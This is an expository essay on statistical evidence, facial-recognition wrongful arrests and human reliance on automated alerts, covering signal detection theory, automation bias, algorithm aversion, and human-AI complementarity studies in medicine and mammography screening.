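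Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a belief about a probability can itself be knowledge, and that a court needs such knowledge even to find that a defendant is more likely than not to be liable. She holds that knowledge requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, including the possibility that the defendant is an exception to the statistic, which a market share can't rule out. Moss adds that we often have a moral duty to keep this possibility in mind when we judge people. If she is right, the caseworker could have a 99% alert and still not know that the man is probably a fraudster.

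### Moral encroachment

Rima Basu and Renée Bolinger argue that the amount of evidence a person needs before they may believe something depends partly on what a mistake would do to the person judged. This view, called *moral encroachment*, applies to what the caseworker may conclude about the man even if she does nothing, whereas the action threshold governs only what she should do.

In a standard example, a white woman at the historian John Hope Franklin's Washington club took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men there may have been attendants, which would have made her guess statistically likely. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Basu argues that a belief of this kind can itself wrong a person. Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020), puts more weight on the accumulation of errors, which fall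 repeatedly on the same people if everyone relies on the same generalisation.

Moral encroachment explains why the agency needs more evidence to call a man a cheat than to telephone him. It doesn't solve the Blue Bus case, where the company stands to lose the same amount whichever kind of evidence the court uses. John may stand to lose only the price of a ticket, yet a 99% probability still seems inadequate. High stakes are a reason to demand stronger evidence, but they don't show that the evidence must be connected to what the person did.

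### Three replies

One reply is that all evidence is statistical at some level. Of a hundred buses that the eyewitness identifies as Blue Bus buses, about thirty will belong to other companies, so her testimony also rests on a frequency. This reply challenges the second premise by denying that any evidence has a tie that frequencies lack. It defeats the crude view that numbers are the problem, but not the view of Thomson or of Enoch and colleagues, who accept that witnesses are fallible and argue that the witness would probably have said something different if the facts had been different.

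DNA evidence is a better counterexample to the same premise. Courts readily accept DNA matches, even though the laboratory reports a group frequency, which is how rarely the genetic profile occurs in a population. But if the suspect left the blood, that explains the match, and if someone else left it, there would most probably be no match. A group frequency can therefore measure the strength of evidence that is tied to the person. This refutes the second premise as a claim about all scores, but it doesn't justify acting on a score that depends only on postcode and age, and it doesn't help the organisers who sue John.

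The third reply rejects the first premise because refusing to use accurate scores also has victims. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would want your children tried in criminal courts that convict only on sensitive evidence or in courts that convict fewer innocent people, and they choose the second. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they call the opposite preference "knowledge-fetishism". *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, likewise denies that philosophical worries unrelated to accuracy straightforwardly justify a ban on statistical proof.

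Enoch and colleagues still want the law to treat statistical evidence with suspicion, because of how it affects incentives. If a court will find against John whether or not he buys a ticket, the law gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a claimant whose payment stops because his bank account is new can't protect himself by being honest.

The third reply seems right about many protective decisions. A doctor can treat a patient for sepsis on a statistical risk because treatment accuses nobody and the patient stands to benefit. The reply is less convincing about blame, since the number of frauds prevented has no bearing on whether this man is a cheat. Stopping a housing payment falls between the two. The agency may call it a precaution, but the claimant bears the loss and will probably take it as an accusation. The original argument still supports a narrower claim, that a score can't by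 itself justify treating the man as dishonest if it would have been just as high had he been honest.

### A reason to investigate and a reason to act

Such a score can still justify an investigation, which leaves open whether the man did anything wrong. Investigation also tends to supply the missing tie, because the landlord's answer depends on whether the man really rents the room. A telephone call or a home visit is still something the agency does to a person. It doesn't presume guilt, as stopping a payment does, but the burden on honest claimants grows with repetition. If the score depends mainly on postcode, honest people at the same addresses will answer the same questions year after year.

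Many police forces apply this distinction to facial recognition, in which software compares a face with a database of photographs. Under their policies, a match is an investigative lead and is never enough on its own for an arrest. In the United States, an arrest requires *probable cause*, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime.

The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio shows how a lead can become an arrest. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* sets out the facts as Osorio pleads them. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash an allegedly fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought the man's Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and the man left. Security cameras recorded his face clearly.

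Some weeks later, Detective Ryan Kilmer confirmed that the licence was fake and ran a still from the video through a facial recognition system. It returned a police mugshot of Osorio and a photograph from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer accepted the match, although Osorio had a different head shape, haircut, features and complexion from the man in the video. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot "using investigative tools" and that the two men matched.

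On 9 January 2025, police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. (ID Tech, a trade publication, dates the arrest to 2024.) Florida sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check. Kilmer's department had a policy that facial recognition could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

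Osorio sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge had to assume Osorio's account was true, so Kilmer may still win at trial.

### Why a match is only a lead

A facial recognition match has a causal tie to the crime that John's presence in the stadium lacks, because the culprit's face helped to cause the match. But police often can't tell how strong this evidence is. After a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in November 2023, a search returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, as a 93% match. That figure is the software's measure of how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same man.

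The strength of a facial recognition match depends on the database as much as on the likeness. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the system holds about 40 million photographs. If only one photograph in a million looked as much like the suspect as Dillon's did, the system would hold about 40 such photographs. Dillon argues in his lawsuit, described in WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), that if the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate the system returns is wrong.

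A restaurant employee also picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. But the search had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and a witness may choose him for the same reason. The line-up therefore added much less evidence than it seemed to, like the shared telephone number that the caseworker finds in the file.

Better evidence was available. The suspect had picked up a McDonald's order placed in advance, but the lawsuit claims that police never asked McDonald's for the account or payment records, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man as a Child Abductor* (2026). A search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's vehicles nearby. The ACLU, the civil liberties group representing Dillon, alleges in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the officer left this out of the warrant application. Prosecutors dropped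 the charges after his lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work that day.

Two police forces can treat the same facial recognition match differently. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, whom a search linked to bank thefts in North Dakota. According to the suit, police in West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while police in neighbouring Fargo used it to get a warrant. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody. The article also cites Clare Garvie of the Policing Project for a count of at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches, as of September 2026.

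The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine documented cases in March 2026, when other lists were already longer. An error rate can't be calculated from any of these counts because nobody has published how many arrests follow a match, and an ACLU lawyer says that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of the software.

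Requiring corroboration can also make serious crimes harder to prosecute. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports a ruling that a Clearview AI match was not probable cause, which the outlet expected to end a murder prosecution. But people who are wrongly arrested don't always get a remedy. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of facial recognition, and held her for ten hours. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that a judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

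The rule has fewer drawbacks when officers can check a match on the spot. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives figures from a live trial in Western Australia, where cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. About 96% of the alerts were correct, the same figure as in the prison yard. Western Australia's police still may not arrest anyone on an alert alone, but an officer who receives one is usually close enough to ask the person's name.

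## How alerts change what people notice and decide

An alert gives people a reason to check, but it can also change how they judge what they find. A caseworker who opens a file because of an alert may find a smudged payslip suspicious, though she would have ignored it in any other file. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes two effects the alert may have had. It may have made her better at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones, or only more willing to call a claim fraudulent.

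### Telling claims apart and being ready to say "fraud"

Suppose the caseworker reads claims without the system's help and forms an impression of how suspicious each one is. Fraudulent claims look more suspicious on average, but some honest people have chaotic papers and some fraudsters have neat ones. The theory represents her impressions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for honest claims and one for fraudulent ones. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how well she tells the two kinds of claim apart. The level of suspicion at which she says "fraud" is her *criterion*.

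Researchers calculate *d′* from her answers. Her hit rate and false alarm rate are the sensitivity and false positive rate of her own judgements. Then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose her *d′* is 2. An alert lowers her criterion by half a standard deviation, and the absence of one raises it by the same amount:

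| | Criterion (standard deviations above the average honest claim) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| System, alert | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| System, no alert | 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 2 |

The reviewer reads files no better than before, and she now suspects more than twice as many honest people. But if the agency looked only at claims with alerts, it would see her catch more fraud and might conclude that the system had improved her judgement.

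The shift does harm if the alerts are worthless. Suppose the system attached them at random to half of all claims. Overall, she would catch 67% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 9% of the honest claimants, compared with 69% and 7% when she worked alone.

If the alerts are informative, she should shift her criterion. According to the theory, when the alert is independent of what she finds in the file, the right shift is the natural logarithm of the alert's likelihood ratio divided by her *d′*. For the agency's alert, with a ratio of 18, that is about 1.4 standard deviations. For the first version of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan, with a ratio of about 1.9, it would be only 0.3. Someone who reacts equally strongly to both alerts is therefore misjudging at least one of them.

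### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alerting system in two ways. *Compliance* means acting when an alert appears, and *reliance* means relaxing when none does. A nurse who goes to the bedside whenever the sepsis alert appears is complying. If she also checks less often on patients without an alert, she is relying on the system too. Each habit saves effort when the system is right and leads to its own kind of error when it is wrong:

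| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, and the nurse acts | She treats a sick patient early | *Error of commission*: she treats a patient who doesn't need it |
| No alert, and the nurse relaxes | She has more time for others | *Error of omission*: she overlooks a sick patient |

Changing the alert threshold should push compliance and reliance in opposite directions. If the hospital lowers it, nurses can more safely relax when there is no alert (reliance), but should give each alert less weight (compliance). If the hospital asks nurses only whether they "trust the system", it can't tell whether their answers reflect compliance or reliance.

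Experience also tends to reduce the caseworker's compliance but not her reliance. When she calls an honest claimant, she usually learns that the alert was false, but nobody tells her about the ten fraudulent claims in 10,000 that raised no alert. These omissions are hardly her own errors, however, because the agency decided that nobody would read claims below the threshold.

Errors of omission may be harder to catch, even when someone is looking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, by Matzen and colleagues, people had more trouble noticing when an AI system missed a target than when it raised a false alarm. This is probably because a false alarm gives a person something specific to check, whereas a missed target could be anywhere.

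### Alarm fatigue and rare targets

*Alarm fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. The decline is partly learned, because the caseworker deals with 495 false alerts for every 90 correct ones and comes to expect the next one to be false. The rest comes from a shortage of time. If each alert takes 20 minutes, all 585 take 195 hours, and she spends 165 of those hours on honest claimants.

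Although most alerts are false, she would be wrong to ignore them, because at the costs assumed earlier the average alert still justifies a telephone call. If she responded to alerts only as often as they turned out to be right, and chose them at random, she would follow up about 90 of the 585 and find about 14 of the 90 frauds the system had flagged. The system would still have a sensitivity of 90%, but the agency would catch only about 14% of all the fraud.

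Fatigue can also spread from less accurate alerts to more accurate ones. Only 4.3% of the alerts about newly separated claimants were correct, compared with 21.4% of the others. If the caseworker can't tell the two groups apart, she will learn to ignore the more accurate alerts too.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and signal detection theory explains why this can happen even when they are careful. A reader with a *d′* of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should set her criterion midway between the two peaks if half of all claims are fraudulent. She will then catch 84% of the frauds. If only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, she should demand much stronger evidence, and she will catch only 10%. If, at that same fraud rate, she counts a missed fraud as 20 times as bad as a false alarm,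 she will catch 58%.

Searchers also tend to give up sooner when they rarely find anything, and so miss things they never looked at. Both effects would weaken a spot check of the agency's claims that received no alert, since only about one in 940 of them is fraudulent. A reviewer who goes through a few hundred and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the system misses little fraud.

### Automation bias

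Alarm fatigue makes people ignore alerts, whereas automation bias makes them follow the system too readily. Research on automation bias developed in aviation in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored it and recommended actions. Those with the computer were worse at monitoring. They missed events it had not announced and followed recommendations that contradicted their training and instruments.

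Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when their aircraft passed certain points or a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times over eight flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced them. Skitka warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but their other instruments never did.

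The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. An instrument on the same screen contradicted each one, but students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

People can evidently believe a system is fallible and still leave the monitoring to it. On average, these students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Yet both kinds of error were more common among students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

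Students who had the aid did better overall than those without it, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68. The aid helped on the many events it announced correctly but hurt performance on the few where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, although none of the subjects were pilots.

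Skitka's second experiment suggests that compliance and reliance respond to different remedies. Its 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Those whose training explained errors of omission and commission followed fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training (2.59 of six compared with 3.84), but missed just as many unannounced events. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. In a later hiring experiment, reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people checked applicants' data more thoroughly after a warning about system errors, but not after a reminder that they were responsible for the decision.

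*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls it *weak* automation bias when someone follows a machine's wrong instruction without looking at the contrary evidence, and *strong* automation bias when they see the evidence but side with the machine. The caseworker shows the weak form if she stops a payment without opening the file, and the strong form if she reads the landlord's confirmation of the tenancy and stops it anyway. People can also look at evidence without taking it in, as Bainbridge's operators could with the numbers in their logs, so a record that someone opened the file doesn't show that they considered what was in it.

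Romeo and Conti's review suggests that wrong automated advice still misleads people, as it did in early flight simulator studies. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In a study by Bond and colleagues of 30 physicians reading heart traces, wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among trainee cardiologists and from 86% to 27% among the others.

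Experience helps only partly. In the mammogram study, it reduced errors of commission, but errors of omission were similar at every level of experience. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another experiment, in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. One of the researchers suggests that experts can check an AI's explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Novices who come to depend on such advice may also never acquire the skill that protects experts.

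The most common measure in the 35 studies was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. Agreement alone can't establish automation bias, because some people would have made the same mistake without any advice. The review also looked specifically for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so it can't show how common they are in ordinary work.

### Advice that people resist

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. In 9% of the changes they made to their answers, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one although the AI was right. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as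 a possible explanation, especially among the experienced examiners. But they might have disregarded equally good advice from a colleague just as often.

People's opinions of a system are a poor predictor of whether they will resist it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice presented as coming from either an AI or a human. Romeo and Conti report that the radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality but followed it anyway. Their review also covers Horowitz and Kahn, who found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, while people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. Those with extensive knowledge came closest to the right balance.

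*Selective adherence* means accepting advice when it fits what one already believes. In an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, described in Romeo and Conti's review, participants used an algorithm's scores to help decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to dismiss low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than Dutch teachers with similar scores. The researchers found no general deference to the algorithm. Two other studies in the review also found no evidence of automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing view.

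An operator can make unfair decisions from fair scores by following alerts more readily for some people than for others. Suppose the caseworker telephones most claimants after an alert but stops the payment at once if the claimant is the sort of person she already distrusts. The alert has lowered the amount of evidence she needs to stop a payment, but only for that group. The agency would not detect this problem if it checked only the scores.

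Selective adherence also wastes the most useful advice. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, and argues that physicians do not know how to use a prediction that conflicts with their own beliefs. A doctor who accepts only the predictions she agrees with will make the same decisions as before, but with more confidence.

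### Failing to learn that the system is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether operators discover a bad system by watching outcomes, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

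In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the 105 physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues counted 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, as the correct answer. In the second experiment, which had 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they had the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

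| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced which patients the physicians treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. About 13 of the "low sensitivity" patients went untreated, and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right. The labels also seemed to come true, because at the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with only 14 of the others.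 This difference arose only because more of the first group got the drug.

That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. But the average physician would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and 8 in the other. People who count a treatment's successes without asking how many patients would have recovered anyway will think it works, and works better where they used it more. Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion. Within each group, physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it more effective.

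The invented agency could have the same problem. Unless its caseworkers also investigate some claims without alerts, the system will always appear right about where fraud occurs.

The physicians had no patient histories, no medical knowledge of the invented disease, and no information about whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may therefore have been reasonable, but they argue that 60 observed outcomes should at least have changed the final ratings. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

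### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. The 44 physicians, recruited from medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

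Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registered plan in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

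The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

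But the trial had no group without advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors. If a physician would score 75% alone, 85% with good advice and 73% with bad advice, the bad advice lowers her score by only 2 points, although the gap between good and bad advice is 12. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. A later experiment, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests whether a nudge helps 72 physicians with similar training.

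### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a confidently worded but mistaken note from a senior colleague may also miss the right diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't show whether this objection is right, because all the advice in it came from ChatGPT.

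To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give physicians identical wrong advice and randomly vary whether they attribute it to an AI or to a colleague. They would also need a group without advice, to show how many mistakes physicians make by themselves. The two explanations predict different results:

| Group | If wrong advice from any source misleads | If people defer especially to machines |
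|---|---|---|
| No advice | Baseline | Baseline |
| Wrong advice, attributed to a colleague | Score falls | Score falls less, or not at all |
| Wrong advice, attributed to an AI | Score falls by the same amount | Score falls further |

Some physicians should also receive correct advice under each label. If the AI label makes them follow both good and bad advice more often, it has made them more willing to accept advice, but no better or worse at judging it.

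Existing comparisons give mixed results. Gaube and colleagues' experiment supports the reply, since by Romeo and Conti's account physicians tended to follow the advice whether it came from an AI or a human. However, it used only eight cases, and its participants were mostly less experienced physicians. Vinas and colleagues' earlier experiments with members of the public offer some further support, because people failed to correct the patient labels even though the researchers had not explicitly described them as the work of an AI. In contrast, Romeo and Conti describe a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger over money relied more on advice labelled as an AI's than on advice labelled as a human expert's, even when it contradicted the other information they had.

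So the reply may well be right about medical diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues have good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even after training and when they are free to ignore it, but no evidence that the wrong advice was more persuasive because it came from a machine.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and recorded their decisions before and after a diagnostic signal. Some physicians were told that the signal was an AI prediction, and others that it was a dipstick result with the same accuracy. This separates the effect of the AI label from that of the information. To settle the dispute over Qazi's trial, a study would also need a group told that the same signal was another doctor's opinion.

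Even that comparison would test only the effect of the label. A language model may also mislead people because it writes fluently and gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and those reasons would be just as persuasive if people thought a colleague had written them. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare errors that a model wrote with errors that doctors wrote, without telling participants the source of either.

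## Whether a person and a system together decide better than either alone

Wrong advice makes people decide worse, but most advice from a good system is right. A person and a system show *complementarity*, also called synergy, if they decide better together than either does alone. *Augmentation* is a weaker result, in which the person decides better with the system than without it.

If an agency finds that its caseworkers make fewer mistakes with a system's help, it has shown augmentation, but the system might still decide as well or better alone. Augmentation may be enough where the law requires a person to decide, and accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved.

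### When review improves on the system

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90% of cases. The operator accepts 95% of its correct outputs and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| System wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

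Together, the operator and the system are right in 88.5% of cases. The system alone is right in 90%, so the operator's review has made the result worse. If the operator alone would have been right 80% of the time, the two together are still 8.5 points more accurate than she is.

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *s* the share of its correct outputs that the operator accepts, and *c* the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects. Their joint accuracy is *as* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review helps when this is greater than *a*, which means

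*c* > *a*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *a*).

Here the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1, so she must correct more than 45% of the system's errors. If the system were 95% accurate and she still accepted 95% of its correct outputs, she would have to correct more than 95% of its errors. With a 98% accurate system, even correcting every error wouldn't make up for the correct outputs she rejected. She does better by overriding less often, because if she accepts 99% of the original system's correct outputs, she only has to correct more than 9% of its errors.

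This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The operator in the table corrects 30 errors and introduces 45, so review is still worthwhile if each error she corrects would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as each one she introduces.

The result also depends on which outputs the caseworker reviews, because she could improve the decisions about claims with alerts and make the others worse. Suppose the invented benefits agency would otherwise stop every payment that raised an alert. Of its 585 alerts, 90 are correct. If she wrongly releases 5% of those 90, she lets four or five frauds through, but clearing just five of the 495 honest claimants would offset that. If she instead reviews the 9,415 claims without alerts and wrongly stops 1% of the honest ones, she stops 94 honest claims to find at most ten frauds.

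Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of the condition. They assume the system is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer on which both agree. The pair then outperforms either alone if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones.

### What the experiments found

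*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a system outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But they did worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

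The results varied widely. Where people were better than the system, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the system was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing from fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though this estimate comes from only 34 effects and the true gain could be zero. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

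Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven clinical studies, in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Complementarity appeared in three of the studies. In all three the doctors were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. The table shows two tasks from each paper:

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together | Source |
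|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) |
| Classifying knee lesions on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Diagnosing colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. People who could classify only 55% of hotel reviews correctly had little basis for judging when the system was wrong.

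In all four failures, the doctors kept their own answer in most disagreements with the AI, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. In the knee study, for example, the radiologists' first answer differed from the AI's 507 times. They kept their own answer 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but these figures, which are their own, suggest otherwise. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, however, so doctors may behave differently with a system they know from daily work.

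Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems and found similar results. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Pairs did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis can't show that the division of labour caused the improvement.

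AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, but reviews of medical studies agree with its overall findings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which analysed 52 clinical studies, concludes that teams of clinicians and AI rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and that junior clinicians benefit more than senior ones.

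### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested a way to use fewer readings. According to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

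| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers showed, as they had intended, that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference could be due to chance. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and held for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

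*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%. Dropping the second reading for 90% of women would by itself save 45% of readings, so having fewer radiologists read each mammogram explains the saving without assuming that they read faster.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. This suggests that most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found later, or perhaps never. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of them were small invasive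 cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

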